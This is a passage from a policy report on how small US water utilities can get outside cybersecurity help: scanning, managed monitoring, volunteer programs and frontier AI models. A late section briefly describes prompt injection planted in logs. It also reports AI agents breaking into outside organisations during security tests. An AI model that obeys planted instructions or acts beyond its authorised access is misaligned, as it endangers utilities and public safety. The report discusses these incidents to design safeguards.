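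Participants also have to act on the reports. Detectify, which sells scanning, studied 1,293 of its customers in the United States, Britain and the Nordic countries. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports that public-sector customers resolved 8.3% of their critical and high-severity findings within 90 days, the lowest rate of five sectors, compared with 46.2% for consumer goods companies. These customers had sought out a scanner, and Detectify had confirmed the flaws with working test attacks, so ignorance and false alarms explain little of the gap. Detectify's chief executive blamed old equipment, slow purchasing, scarce specialists and systems that belong to another department.

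Most of Detectify's findings are about websites, and taking a controller off the internet may be simpler than fixing an old web application. But a weekly email probably won't be enough for a town that needs a council vote to pay its integrator.

### The service in late 2026

CISA's scanning appears to be running, but its future is uncertain. The agency published a new fact sheet for water utilities in January, with testimonials from operators. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that, because of its workload, the agency then ended six other free services in September, including the Cyber Resilience Reviews that its regional staff carried out.

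The scans were probably not among the six. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *CISA cuts critical infrastructure security services, concerns grow over the shrinking agency* says that older versions of CISA's free self-assessment program still contain all six. That program uses questionnaires, so an automated network scan couldn't be one of its modules. On 24 September, three weeks after the cuts, CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, also offered state and local officials free vulnerability scanning in its election security plan, according to Newsroom America's summary.

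CISA's strategy of 26 October puts every service under review. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026), the agency will begin reviewing its core services within 60 days, by Christmas, and submit a plan within 180 days, by late April 2027. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) relays a report that the strategy doesn't identify which services will lose resources, and that cuts have affected about a third of the agency's staff.

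CISA's scanning service has a good chance of surviving because it is mostly automated and each extra participant costs little. The people who answer questions about the reports are more likely to be cut, and small utilities depend on them most. A developer that wants to build on the service should wait for the April plan before assuming that this help will still be available.

Private offers can fill a gap, though often only briefly. After the July attacks, Invicti (2026), which sells application security software, offered qualifying water utilities three months of free scanning, with an engineer to help them interpret the results. The free scans would miss a modem that the integrator installs in the fourth month. Many towns also take longer than three months to approve a repair.

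### Services that don't wait for enrolment

Since late 2022, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has scanned internet-accessible systems hosted in the United Kingdom without asking each owner first. It connects much as a browser would, records the response, and publishes its scanners' addresses. Owners can ask to be excluded. The centre scans mainly to learn how vulnerable the country's systems are overall. Organisations that want alerts about their own systems sign up separately for a free service called Early Warning.

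Another British service, the Vulnerability Monitoring Service, continuously scans about 6,000 public bodies, tells them what to fix and tracks each problem until it is resolved. The government reported in February 2026 that the typical time to fix weaknesses in domain-name records, which direct traffic to websites, had fallen from about 50 days to eight.

Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity searches for vulnerable systems and sends their owners "spear warnings", even if the owners have not registered. There seems to be no public comparison between the systems it warned about and similar ones whose owners were not warned, so the warnings' effect is hard to judge.

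The volunteer-run Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) picks one serious flaw, searches the internet for systems that have it, and emails the owners or their internet providers. Its best-known case involved Kaseya VSA, a program that IT contractors use to manage their customers' computers. In July 2021 criminals used flaws in the program to spread ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. DIVD had been helping Kaseya fix such flaws, and it sent lists of exposed servers to Kaseya and to national response teams. Over about two days, the number of reachable servers fell from more than 2,200 to fewer than 140.

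CISA runs a comparable scheme for American operators. Since 2023, its Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot has looked for flaws that ransomware gangs commonly exploit and has contacted the owners of affected systems, whether or not they had enrolled.

| Service | Who is covered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA scanning | Organisations that sign up | Exposure typically down 40% in the first year |
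| CISA ransomware warnings | Operators whose vulnerable devices CISA can trace | 852 of 1,754 devices (49%) patched, protected or offline after a warning in 2023 |
| UK Vulnerability Monitoring Service | About 6,000 public bodies | Domain weaknesses fixed in about 8 days instead of 50 |
| DIVD's Kaseya case | Anyone with a reachable server | More than 2,200 servers reduced to fewer than 140 in about two days |

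All four are before-and-after figures, which means they can include changes that had other causes. Kaseya was telling its customers to switch off their servers during the same two days, so DIVD's work doesn't explain the whole drop. The 49% has a similar problem, since some owners would have patched without a warning.

Even so, these results are much better than those of the researchers' emails. A familiar sender probably explains part of the difference, and urgency also contributes, at least for Kaseya. The British monitoring service also repeats its requests, which a single email can't do.

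### Permission to scan

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation but doesn't mention scanning. In 2000 a federal court in Georgia held, in *Moulton v. VC3*, that a contractor who had scanned another firm's server had not damaged it as the Act defines damage. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Neither fully protects people who scan others' systems, because other courts needn't follow the Georgia ruling and a later administration can withdraw the policy.

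In practice the need for consent depends on how far the scanner goes.

| What the scanner does | Consent |
|---|---|
| Searches records that a company such as Censys already holds | None |
| Connects to a public address and reads the reply | Often none, though American law leaves some doubt |
| Tries a default password, or sends a test attack to confirm a flaw | Signed form |
| Tests anything inside the network | Signed form, and someone on site |

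A good authorization form lists the addresses, the permitted tests and the dates, and names a person at the utility who can stop the scan. The signer must also have the authority to approve it. If the integrator owns the modem or a hosting company runs the billing website, the utility's signature may not cover those systems. Wiz limits its agent to cases "where authorized", which is sensible for a tool that searches for ways to break in.

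The EU's NIS2 directive lets national incident response teams scan the publicly accessible systems of essential and important organisations without being asked, provided the scan is non-intrusive and doesn't harm their services. But the directive generally covers only medium-sized and larger companies, so the smallest operators may fall outside it unless national law goes further.

Finding the owner raises a separate legal problem, because a carrier won't tell an outsider which customer has a particular modem. Since 2021, US law has let CISA subpoena internet providers to identify the customer behind a vulnerable critical infrastructure system. AI developers don't have that power. A developer could contribute the analysis while CISA identifies and contacts the owners, which would suit both better than the developer contacting thousands of utilities itself.

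Scanning by default reaches more operators than waiting for them to sign up, but it may not lead to proportionally more repairs. For example, if one in ten of the 45,000 small community water systems has an exposed device, 4,500 systems are exposed. If 5% of systems enrol in an opt-in service, it would find 225 of the exposed ones, and if two-thirds of their owners act, 150 would be repaired. A default scan might trace the owners of half the exposed systems, or 2,250, and if one in ten acts on an unexpected warning, 225 would be repaired. The default scan would therefore warn ten times as many utilities but lead to only 50% more repairs.

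The number of repairs depends mostly on how many recipients act on the warning. At the 49% rate that CISA reported, the same default scan would lead to about 1,100 repairs. All the other figures are assumptions, but based on them, paying for a trusted caller would probably do more good than paying for a better scanner.

The two methods work well together. A public body could lightly check every operator by default and let any of them opt out. When it finds an exposed system, it could send the operator a warning and a consent form for deeper tests. An operator that has just learned that strangers can see its pump controls has a better reason to sign than one that receives a leaflet.

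### Why scans of control equipment have to be light

Many controllers have little memory and simple network software written for a closed plant network, so an unexpected message can freeze them. Some accept only a few connections at a time, so a scanner that holds one open may keep the operator's own screen from connecting. Older industrial protocols often use the same unprotected channel for reading a value and changing it, so a mistake in the scanning software could change a value it was meant only to read.

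Scans inside plants have disrupted industrial equipment. An early edition of the guide to industrial control security from NIST, the American standards institute, describes three cases. In the first, a nine-foot robotic arm on standby swung through half a circle during a simple search for active devices on its network. In the second, a similar search at a chip factory froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. In the third, testers locked up a gas utility's control system, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

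The same kind of fault would quickly affect a water system. Testimony from the federal government's audit office (GAO, 2026) mentioned a system that had to stop pumping at one station and switch to manual operation after an attack. If a free scan caused this, the utility would probably never accept help again from whoever ran it, and neither would its neighbours.

A hosted scan should connect slowly, read only what the device shows to anyone who connects, and never send commands to a controller or guess its password. It can often avoid the industrial protocol. Censys found that more than 80% of exposed industrial hosts also run an ordinary service such as a web page, which may be enough to identify the device. One careful connection adds little risk, because attackers and research companies already probe every exposed address many times a day.

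AI agents make these limits more important. A conventional scanner sends the same messages every time, so an engineer can test them beforehand on a spare controller, but an agent that chooses its next step may try something nobody tested. Wiz's agent worked on websites and applications, where a mistake would rarely disrupt physical equipment such as a pump. For control equipment, it is safer to have ordinary software collect the responses and let the model read only the recorded results, with no connection to the device.

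### What an outside scan can't see

An outside scan covers only what someone without a login can reach from the internet. It won't show that the office computers and pump controls share a network, or that the only backup is on the same machine as the original.

Scanning also misses remote access connections that start inside the utility's network. Programs such as TeamViewer usually connect out to the vendor's servers, so a scan of the utility's address finds no open port, but an intruder with the password can still take over the screen. A scan also misses an old telephone modem that answers calls from the integrator, because the modem isn't on the internet.

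A scan also reveals little about passwords. It can find a login page, but it can't tell whether people share the password or, without trying to log in, whether it is still the manufacturer's default. This matters little for a controller, since the right advice is to take it off the public internet either way, but for a billing system that customers have to reach, the password may be the main weakness.

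A clean report can therefore do harm if the utility takes it as proof of safety. The report should list what the scan couldn't check and include a few questions for the staff, such as who can connect from home and when someone last restored a backup. The American Water Works Association, the profession's main body, has an assessment tool that could take this further. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) says it produces a prioritised list of protections for each utility. The tool relies on someone at the utility knowing the answers.

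Outside scans could still find many exposed devices. On 17 November, nearly four months after the attacks in Minnesota, Securin could reach 791 Rockwell MicroLogix 1400 controllers over the internet. Another security firm, Forescout, found that seven in ten exposed units of this kind were connected through mobile networks. A scanner could list all 791 in an afternoon, but tracing their owners and getting an integrator to each site would take months, and people who know the equipment would have to do most of that work.

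## Can someone else operate the tools?

An outside scan can find an exposed device, but it can't detect an intruder already on a utility's network. Firms that provide managed detection and response (MDR) watch for intruders around the clock and call the utility when something looks wrong.

### How a managed service works

Arkansas City, Kansas, suffered the kind of attack these firms look for. In September 2024 the screens that control its water plant went black and a ransom note appeared on several monitors. Matt Metzinger, the only person on the city's IT team, told state legislators that the intruders had been in the plant's systems for three or four days by then, looking for things to exploit. According to HPPR's *Kansas lawmakers hear about efforts to secure utilities* (2026), the city disconnected the plant and ran it by hand. Customers kept their water, but the city spent $60,000 on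 forensic and legal advice and $105,000 on infrastructure, plus overtime.

A monitoring firm would have had those three or four days to notice a login at an odd hour or a strange program spreading between computers, and to phone Metzinger before anything locked up. It might still have missed the intrusion, because intruders often use stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools.

At the two-person utility from earlier, the provider would install software on each office computer that records logins, new programs and network connections and sends this data to the provider. The provider's systems compare the data with known signs of attack and raise alerts. An analyst decides which alerts are real, may disconnect an affected laptop from the network, and then calls the utility.

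Control equipment needs a different sensor, because many controllers can't run extra software. The provider connects a small device to the plant's network switch, which sends it a copy of the traffic. The device passively monitors this traffic and can detect, for example, when a laptop that has never communicated with a controller starts sending it commands. Someone has to visit the plant to install the device, and providers that mainly serve offices may not offer it.

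If the cellular modem at the well house connects straight to the controller, neither sensor will detect an attacker who comes in that way. This gap is serious because, according to TechRadar, the July intruders got into controllers without using conventional software flaws, and contractors often install such modems, sometimes without proper documentation. A provider should therefore run an outside scan and take exposed controllers off the public internet before it installs anything.

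### Where a frontier model fits

A provider's analysts are much better placed than a utility's staff to use a frontier model, because they already have the records the model needs and can usually tell when it is wrong.

| Step | What the provider does | What a model could add | What remains for the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | Fits sensors and learns what is normal | Drafts an equipment list from the traffic | Signs the agreement, lets the installer in, supplies phone numbers |
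| Sort alerts | Dismisses false alarms | Reads each alert alongside related records and ranks it | Nothing |
| Investigate | Traces what the intruder did | Searches logs, explains suspicious scripts, writes a timeline | Answers questions, such as whether the integrator logged in on Tuesday |
| Contain | Cuts off a computer or an account | Suggests which ones, for an analyst to approve | Decides whether to run the plant by hand |
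| Repair | Recommends fixes and makes some of them | Drafts new settings and instructions for the integrator | Approves and pays for the work, checks the pumps |

If setup takes the utility's staff 20 hours and each repair takes five, as in the earlier budget, they would spend 30 hours in a year with two repairs. Running a model themselves would take 134 hours.

The provider would probably save the most time on sorting alerts. Suppose it monitors 500 small utilities, each utility produces ten alerts a day, and an analyst needs five minutes per alert. Sorting them would take about 417 hours a day, the work of 52 analysts. If a model could dismiss nine in ten alerts, about five analysts could handle the rest. The actual saving would be smaller, because simple rules already dismiss many alerts.

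The model would also miss some intrusions. Those 500 utilities would produce about 1.8 million alerts a year. If 18 of the alerts were real intrusions and the model dismissed one in ten of those, it would miss about two a year. Tired analysts miss some too, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two for small utilities. Until someone does, a provider should have analysts recheck a random sample of the alerts its model dismisses.

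Usage credits are also more useful to a provider than to a utility, because the provider has people who can read the model's output and phone someone about it, while the utility would first have to find such people.

### What DEF CON Franklin's volunteers did

The largest attempt to serve small water utilities this way grew out of DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project of the annual hacker conference DEF CON and the University of Chicago's Cyber Policy Initiative. Jake Braun, one of its founders, collected 350 names when he first looked for volunteers, and told The Record that he could probably have found thousands more.

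In a nine-month pilot, unpaid volunteers helped water utilities in Indiana, Oregon, Utah and Vermont. According to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, they were matched to utilities by skill and availability. They mapped control equipment, improved password practices and assessed vulnerabilities. A reporter who covered the project told Scientific American that the volunteers also set up multi-factor authentication, and that utilities often don't know which devices they are running. Someone would still have to fix these basic weaknesses if a utility received a subsidised model account.

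The project recruited nearly 450 volunteers over two years and worked in seven states. Its leaders do not appear to have published how many utilities the volunteers helped or how many weaknesses they fixed, so the results are hard to measure.

Braun told The Register that the original plan was to start with five utilities and expand, he hoped, to hundreds. But he said there was no time to grow gradually, because the country has 50,000 water utilities, attacks from China and Iran were increasing, and the federal government was cutting support for MS-ISAC and the Environmental Protection Agency.

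If Braun could have found thousands of volunteers, willingness to help was not the main limit. Someone has to match each volunteer with a utility, win the utility's trust and fit the work around the volunteer's job. Even if all 450 volunteers finished work at two utilities a year, they would need 50 years to reach the 45,000 small community systems once. A volunteer who sets up better logins also isn't there to watch for intruders months later.

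### The Water Watch Center

DEF CON Franklin first planned a group of small regional security firms that would report to a new body within the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), which already gives technical help to thousands of utilities. According to The Record, the firms would start with monitoring and later add incident response and compliance help.

The Water Watch Center opened on 7 August 2026, less than two weeks after the attacks in Minnesota. University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative's *Hunting Viruses in Your Water System* (2026) announced it at that year's DEF CON conference in Las Vegas. Through the center, Rapid7, Defendify, Legato Security, L1 Secure and Sentinel Technologies provide free service to water utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people.

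When a firm's software detects an attack or a vulnerability, the firm alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility can then fix the problem or, as Cybersecurity Dive explains, ask for one of Franklin's volunteers. This uses volunteers better than the original pairing did, because each one starts with a specific problem and a utility that has asked for help.

The five firms also exchange threat information and patches and pass what they find to NRWA, which acts as the national hub, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If an intruder attacks a utility in Ohio, one in Oregon might then be warned about the method. None of the public accounts covers how quickly the firms share information, or whether NRWA also warns utilities that haven't joined, which far outnumber those that have.

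On 20 November the center announced that it had reached 26 states. Press accounts of how many utilities it serves don't quite agree:

- Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, reported that the center was providing monitoring and assistance in those states, without giving a number in the opening of the story.
- Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, put the number of systems that had contacted the center at more than 100.
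- MATR's *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (2026), a summary of Teale's story, counted more than 100 that were interested or already benefiting.
- Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026), an AI-drafted news summary, gave nearly 100 contacts and added that the first systems were under 24-hour monitoring.

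About 100 utilities had asked about the service, and a smaller, unpublished number were receiving it. A hundred is about 0.2% of the country's small community systems. The center took 15 weeks to hear from that many, and at the same pace it would need more than a century to hear from all of them. The pace could rise as the state rural water associations spread the word, but the center would then have to pay to serve the extra customers.

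If applied strictly, the size limit would exclude Arkansas City, which has about 12,000 residents but a one-person IT team. A limit based on both population and staff would fit the problem better, though it would be harder to check.

The center's money has come from philanthropy so far. Craig Newmark Philanthropies supported the launch, and Franklin pays the firms and is looking for more grants. Braun believes the federal government will eventually have to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

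The firms' descriptions of what utilities will get are still promises. Defendify (2026) says it will supply round-the-clock monitoring and response. Its platform also includes staff training, vulnerability assessments, basic security policies and a dedicated adviser. Its announcement put the number of community water systems at roughly 150,000, three times the right figure. The error is minor, but it is a reason to ask each firm how much it knows about water plants.

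The center is also working with DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Vanderbilt University's Institute for Software Integrated Systems. They are building "digital twins", software copies of the participating utilities' systems, to test and refine automated defences that they eventually aim to use widely.

AI developers could use these copies to measure how often a model contains an attack without interrupting the water supply, and publish the result. A model should not experiment on a working pump, but if it cuts off a controller at the wrong moment on a copy, it floods only a simulated tank. A copy is only as accurate as the inventory behind it, so it would probably omit a modem that nobody had recorded. The partners have published no results yet.

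### OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Network

Public accounts of the Water Watch Center's service don't mention a frontier model. OpenAI, by contrast, says it has now put its models into more than 35 existing products and services from security firms.

OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* offers partners two arrangements. A firm can build the model into a product that the customer uses, or it can run a managed service in which its own trained staff use the model and give the customer the results. A small utility needs the managed service, because someone at the utility would still have to operate the product.

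OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (August 2026) states that access to the underlying model stays with the partner. The partner agrees on the limits of the work with the customer and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. This avoids most of the vetting problem, since the two-person utility never needs an account.

OpenAI gives neither prices nor customer sizes, so nobody outside can count exactly how many of these offers suit small operators. The August announcement named 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The network's own page also describes 16 vendors' uses of the models, and five of the vendors appear on both lists, which makes 27 named firms in all. The five firms in the Water Watch Center are not among them. (SentinelOne, which is, has no connection with Sentinel Technologies.)

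Most of the 16 described uses suit an enterprise with its own security team. Elastic, for example, uses the models to help a customer's analysts sort alerts, and Proofpoint's agent investigates incidents and recommends next steps. At least five, including Cisco's and Tenable's, mainly protect the customer's own AI systems, which a town water department is unlikely to have. None of the descriptions mentions industrial control equipment.

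Three of the vendors' services look closer to what a small operator needs, because the vendor's experts do much of the work. Palo Alto Networks' consulting arm uses the models to search for exposures. SentinelOne's experts use them to examine malware and evidence of break-ins. Sophos uses them to check whether an attacker could really exploit a weakness, and its analysts review the repairs. Sophos also sells to many smaller businesses through local resellers, so its service is probably the most likely of the three to reach a town. These descriptions come from the vendors, and OpenAI published them to attract more partners.

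OpenAI advises organisations that want these services to contact their cybersecurity provider or OpenAI's sales team. Most small utilities have no cybersecurity provider. The closest they have is an integrator, and the named partners include no regional integrators.

OpenAI could narrow this gap quickly by inviting the Water Watch Center's five firms to apply and giving them credits from the $1 billion it has promised to frontline defenders. The firms would still have to show that a model helps, and the digital twins would be a good place to do that.

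### Microsoft's program for rural hospitals

Hospitals have had a similar offer since June 2024, when Microsoft launched its Cybersecurity Program for Rural Hospitals with the White House's support. The program gives small independent hospitals discounts of up to 75% on Microsoft's security products, and gives rural hospitals free training and free security assessments that partner firms carry out.

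Microsoft said in March 2025 that more than 550 hospitals had joined. That is over a quarter of the country's rural hospitals in nine months, a far larger share than any of the water programs has reached. Hospitals were easier to recruit because there are far fewer of them, most already use Microsoft's software, and they usually have some IT staff.

The number of hospitals that joined is a poor measure of repairs, because the assessments only list weaknesses. Microsoft does not seem to have published how many of them were fixed. If each of the 550 hospitals had ten serious weaknesses and fixed them at the 8.3% rate that Detectify found among its public-sector customers, they would have fixed about 460 of 5,500 within 90 days. They might well do better, because an assessor can explain a finding in person. Microsoft could find out by reassessing a sample of the hospitals.

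The program also differs from MDR because hospital staff must still run the discounted products themselves. The program is good evidence that a large vendor can enrol small operators quickly, but weak evidence that enrolment makes them safer.

### When nobody can respond on site

Monitoring is of little use if the provider calls at two in the morning and nobody answers. Goodman (2026), in *Detection Is Not Coordination*, makes this objection to the Water Watch Center. He notes that the person responsible for operations may also be the IT department. Someone has to reach the off-duty operator, gather enough people to decide what to shut down, switch the plant to manual control and keep the state and CISA informed. Goodman writes for BlackBerry, which sells an alerting system for this purpose, but his list is realistic for a utility with four employees.

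Some of the remedies are cheap. During setup, the provider and the utility can agree on three phone numbers to call in order, and write down what the provider may do if nobody answers. For example, the provider might be allowed to cut off an office laptop at once but never to touch a controller. The utility also has to be able to run without its automated controls. Brad Mears, who directs the association of Kansas's city-owned utilities, told the same legislators that each utility needs to know how to do this, and that utilities have developed plans with training and support from national organisations.

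Small operators still need a skilled person who can come to the site. Franklin's volunteers can advise on a repair, but a volunteer in another state can't reset a controller in a well house the same night. An integrator or a neighbouring utility's operator might be able to, and a provider should know which of them can before the first alert.

Goodman's other objection is harder to answer. In May, CISA and allied agencies advised operators to prepare to disconnect vital equipment from the internet and outside vendors, and to keep essential services running that way for up to three months. An internet-based monitoring service would stop working during that time. When Arkansas City's plant was attacked, the city closed all of the plant's connections, which would have cut off any provider monitoring it remotely.

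Disconnecting the plant also cuts off the attacker, so monitoring matters somewhat less during that period, but malicious software already inside could keep working. The sensor on the plant's network should therefore keep storing records locally for an analyst to examine before anyone reconnects the plant.

### Dependence on the provider

Monitoring software has deep access to the computers it protects, and a fault in it can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. A utility should avoid automatic updates on the computer that runs its control screen, or at least delay them until others have tried them.

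An attacker who breaks into the provider could reach every customer, as the criminals who exploited Kaseya's software did in 2021. Small utilities can't audit a provider, so NRWA would have to do it for them.

A frontier model adds another dependency. Washington suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for weeks in the summer, and a provider that had cut its analysts because a model sorted the alerts would have struggled to replace them in that time. Providers should keep a second model available, or enough staff and simple rules to work without any model.

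Free services also end. A utility that leaves one should be able to keep its equipment list, records and network settings, or it will have to start again with the next provider.

### Tiny customers and thin margins

Commercial providers usually charge by the number of computers or users, which makes small utilities unattractive customers. Five hundred utilities with five computers each have 2,500 computers, about as many as one mid-sized company. But a provider serving them would have to deal with 500 networks and 500 security contacts instead of one of each, along with 500 councils that approve repairs and perhaps dozens of integrators. It would have to charge more to cover that work, and most small utilities have no budget for a security team of any kind.

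Frontier models could greatly reduce the work of sorting alerts, but an engineer still has to visit the plant, learn how it works and win the operator's trust. If that takes 20 hours per utility, setting up 500 utilities would take 10,000 hours, or nearly seven people working for a year. Setting up all 45,000 small systems would take 600 people working for a year.

A provider could cut those hours by serving many utilities that use the same controllers, modems and integrator. The Water Watch Center could therefore assign each firm a region or a type of equipment. NRWA's field staff could also install the sensors and collect the phone numbers during their regular visits.

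## What safeguards do these routes need?

Every route that reduces a small utility's work gives someone else its network records, its list of weaknesses or access to its computers. Whoever holds these and the AI systems that work on them need to follow rules.

### The operators who need the most help qualify least easily

OpenAI expects users of its more permissive models to report abuse and meet basic security commitments. The two-person utility could sign such a commitment, but it couldn't report a stolen account because nobody there checks the logins. It would therefore need a working security program before it could qualify for help building one.

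The developers' caution is reasonable. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing an unnamed person and documents, a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. If small operators could get the same model on easier terms, intruders would try their accounts first. But Senate Democrats wrote to the Department of Homeland Security that programs such as Glasswing did not adequately account for the state and local governments that run critical infrastructure.

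Vetting one intermediary eases this conflict, because each utility then only signs a short agreement and never holds a login to the model.

The drawback is that an intermediary holds the findings of all its members in one place. Suppose 45,000 utilities each keep their own findings and intruders break into 1% of them a year. The findings of 450 utilities leak, spread through the year. If 50 intermediaries instead hold the findings of 900 utilities each, and each intermediary has a 1% chance of a break-in every year, the average is still 450 utilities a year. But in about three years out of five nothing leaks, and in the others a thief gets the findings of at least 900 utilities at once. That would be enough for a campaign far larger than the one in Minnesota, so an intermediary has to be much more secure than its members.

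AI makes such a collection more useful to a thief. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, and the best foreign model that anyone can download succeeded in 36%. Frenos did not name the models, and it tested planning, which is easier than carrying out an attack. Still, a stolen file of network diagrams and unfixed flaws would give an attacker the kind of information that Frenos gave the models.

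### Keeping less of other people's data

A 2002 law required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to send the Environmental Protection Agency copies of their vulnerability assessments. Congress ended this central storage with a 2018 law that replaced the copies with a signed certificate that the utility had done the assessment, and the agency offered to return or destroy the copies it held. An intermediary could report to its developer in the same way, giving the number of weaknesses it found and repaired without naming towns.

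Expert agencies can also lose control of such a collection. In January 2024 an intruder got into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments. CISA had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the intruder took any, but it still had to warn the plants that the intruder might have read their files.

An intermediary can limit the damage from a breach by storing little data. It needs a firewall's settings for perhaps a week, and a finding until someone confirms the repair. If it finds six weaknesses a year at each of 900 members, it produces 5,400 findings a year, and would hold 27,000 after five years if it kept them all. If it deletes each one after the repair, and repairs take three months on average, it holds about 1,350 at any time.

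That is 95% fewer, but the remaining findings are the unrepaired ones, which a thief wants most. To protect them, the intermediary should keep each client's data separate. It can encrypt each utility's file with its own key and give an analyst access only to the utilities on that week's list. It can also label findings with numbers instead of town names and keep the list that matches numbers to towns on another system. A thief who steals one analyst's login would then get findings for a few towns instead of 900.

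If an attacker gets in anyway, the intermediary has to tell its members quickly. A utility that hears the same day can unplug its faulty modem that evening. State breach-notification laws usually won't require this notice, because they mostly cover personal information, and a list of faulty modems contains none.

The developer may keep a copy as well. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A firewall file could stay with the developer for weeks after the analyst deletes it. Because the developer has a good reason to keep the copy, the analyst should remove names, addresses and passwords before uploading anything.

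Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse the administration announced in July, may end up with an even larger collection of findings. According to S&P Global, it will use frontier models to send defenders threat and repair information. Intermediaries could give it findings about products without naming the towns that own them.

### Public records, regulators and lawsuits

Many small water utilities are public bodies, so anyone, including an attacker, could request every security report they have received. Many states exempt security details from disclosure. Texas, for example, makes computer network vulnerability reports confidential. But the town clerk has to recognise such a report and claim the exemption in time.

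State laws also require public bodies to keep records for set periods, so a utility that promises to delete everything may break the law. It could keep a short repair notice, such as "replaced modem at Well 3", while the intermediary holds the technical detail until the repair is complete. The state's records office should approve this arrangement first, because some states treat papers a contractor holds for a public body as public records.

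The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 fills some of the gaps between state laws. It exempts cyber threat information, including security vulnerabilities, from open-records laws when a local government shares or receives it. It also bars state regulators from using the information directly to take action against an operator, and it protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing. A packaged finding would probably qualify, though there seems to be little case law on this.

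The Act may soon expire. Congress wrote it to end in September 2025, and it has lapsed twice since then, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December 2026.

The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations want the final bill to keep the extension. It also says a July vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision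 on speech.

The MS-ISAC and Texas pilots should run into early 2027, so a lapse in December would fall during both. Information shared while the Act was in force would keep its protection, but information shared during the gap would not be covered. As a fallback, a utility could use the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date. It protects information that an operator voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security and marks for protection. Protection for the town's own copy of the finding would still depend on state law.

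Even with both laws, a written finding could become evidence against a utility that didn't fix the flaw. Under the 2015 Act, receiving threat information creates no duty to act on it, but a court could still consider what the utility knew when deciding whether it was negligent. Town-owned utilities often have some immunity from lawsuits, but private ones generally don't. Ohio and a few other states offer a legal defence to organisations that follow a recognised security standard, but that defence is for cases about stolen data and wouldn't help much after a pump failure.

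The utility's best protection is probably a dated record of what it did. For example, the operator might record that the council has no money until July and that remote management is switched off until then. Refusing the finding may not be much safer, because a utility that turned down a free check after the July attacks and repeated federal advisories would struggle to argue that nobody had warned it.

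Federal reporting rules may complicate deletion. A 2022 law will require many critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours, once CISA finishes the rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* reports that the agency missed target dates in October 2025 and May 2026, then aimed for September. CISA's 2024 draft would generally exclude water systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, so the two-person utility would be exempt. A large managed provider might be covered, and would then have to keep records of a reported incident for two years.

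### What an AI agent may do in a recipient's systems

If a provider asks an AI agent to confirm that a login flaw is real, the agent might log in and change a setting to prove it. A poorly protected agent might also obey an instruction that an intruder has planted in a log or a controller's project file, such as an instruction to open a connection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

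Written instructions can't be the only thing that stops an agent from changing a pump's settings. If the agent's login allows changes, the agent may eventually make one by mistake or because someone tricked it. The provider should give the agent a read-only login.

Even a read-only login to control equipment is too risky, because a poorly written query can freeze a controller. As with hosted scans, the agent should work only on copies, in this case exported settings and recorded traffic.

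A person should make every change to operational technology (OT), because the consequences are physical. If an agent wrongly changes the settings on a chlorine pump, it could make people ill. The provider can let an agent act alone on office laptops, where wrongly cutting one off means someone loses a morning's work.

The agreement should name the person who approves changes and a deputy for holidays. The approver has to know what a change would do to the plant, so the licensed operator or the integrator is a better choice than the provider's analyst. Each request should state in plain words what will change, what it could affect and how to undo it. The provider has to keep requests rare, because an approver who gets 40 a day will start approving them without reading them.

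Even an approved change can go wrong, so before any work starts, the staff should run the plant by hand for a few hours and store a clean backup off the network. Braham's quick recovery depended on such a backup.

These rules slow the response, and an attacker who uses AI will keep going while the operator is asleep. A utility can reduce the delay by also letting the provider block all connections from the internet to the plant in an emergency when nobody answers. It should first test that the pumps and alarms work without those connections. The provider can then act at night without touching a controller.

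### The suspension of June 2026

Providers can also lose access to a model overnight. After 5 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the country. Under US export controls, giving the technology to a noncitizen counts as an export wherever that person is (Fortune, 2026).

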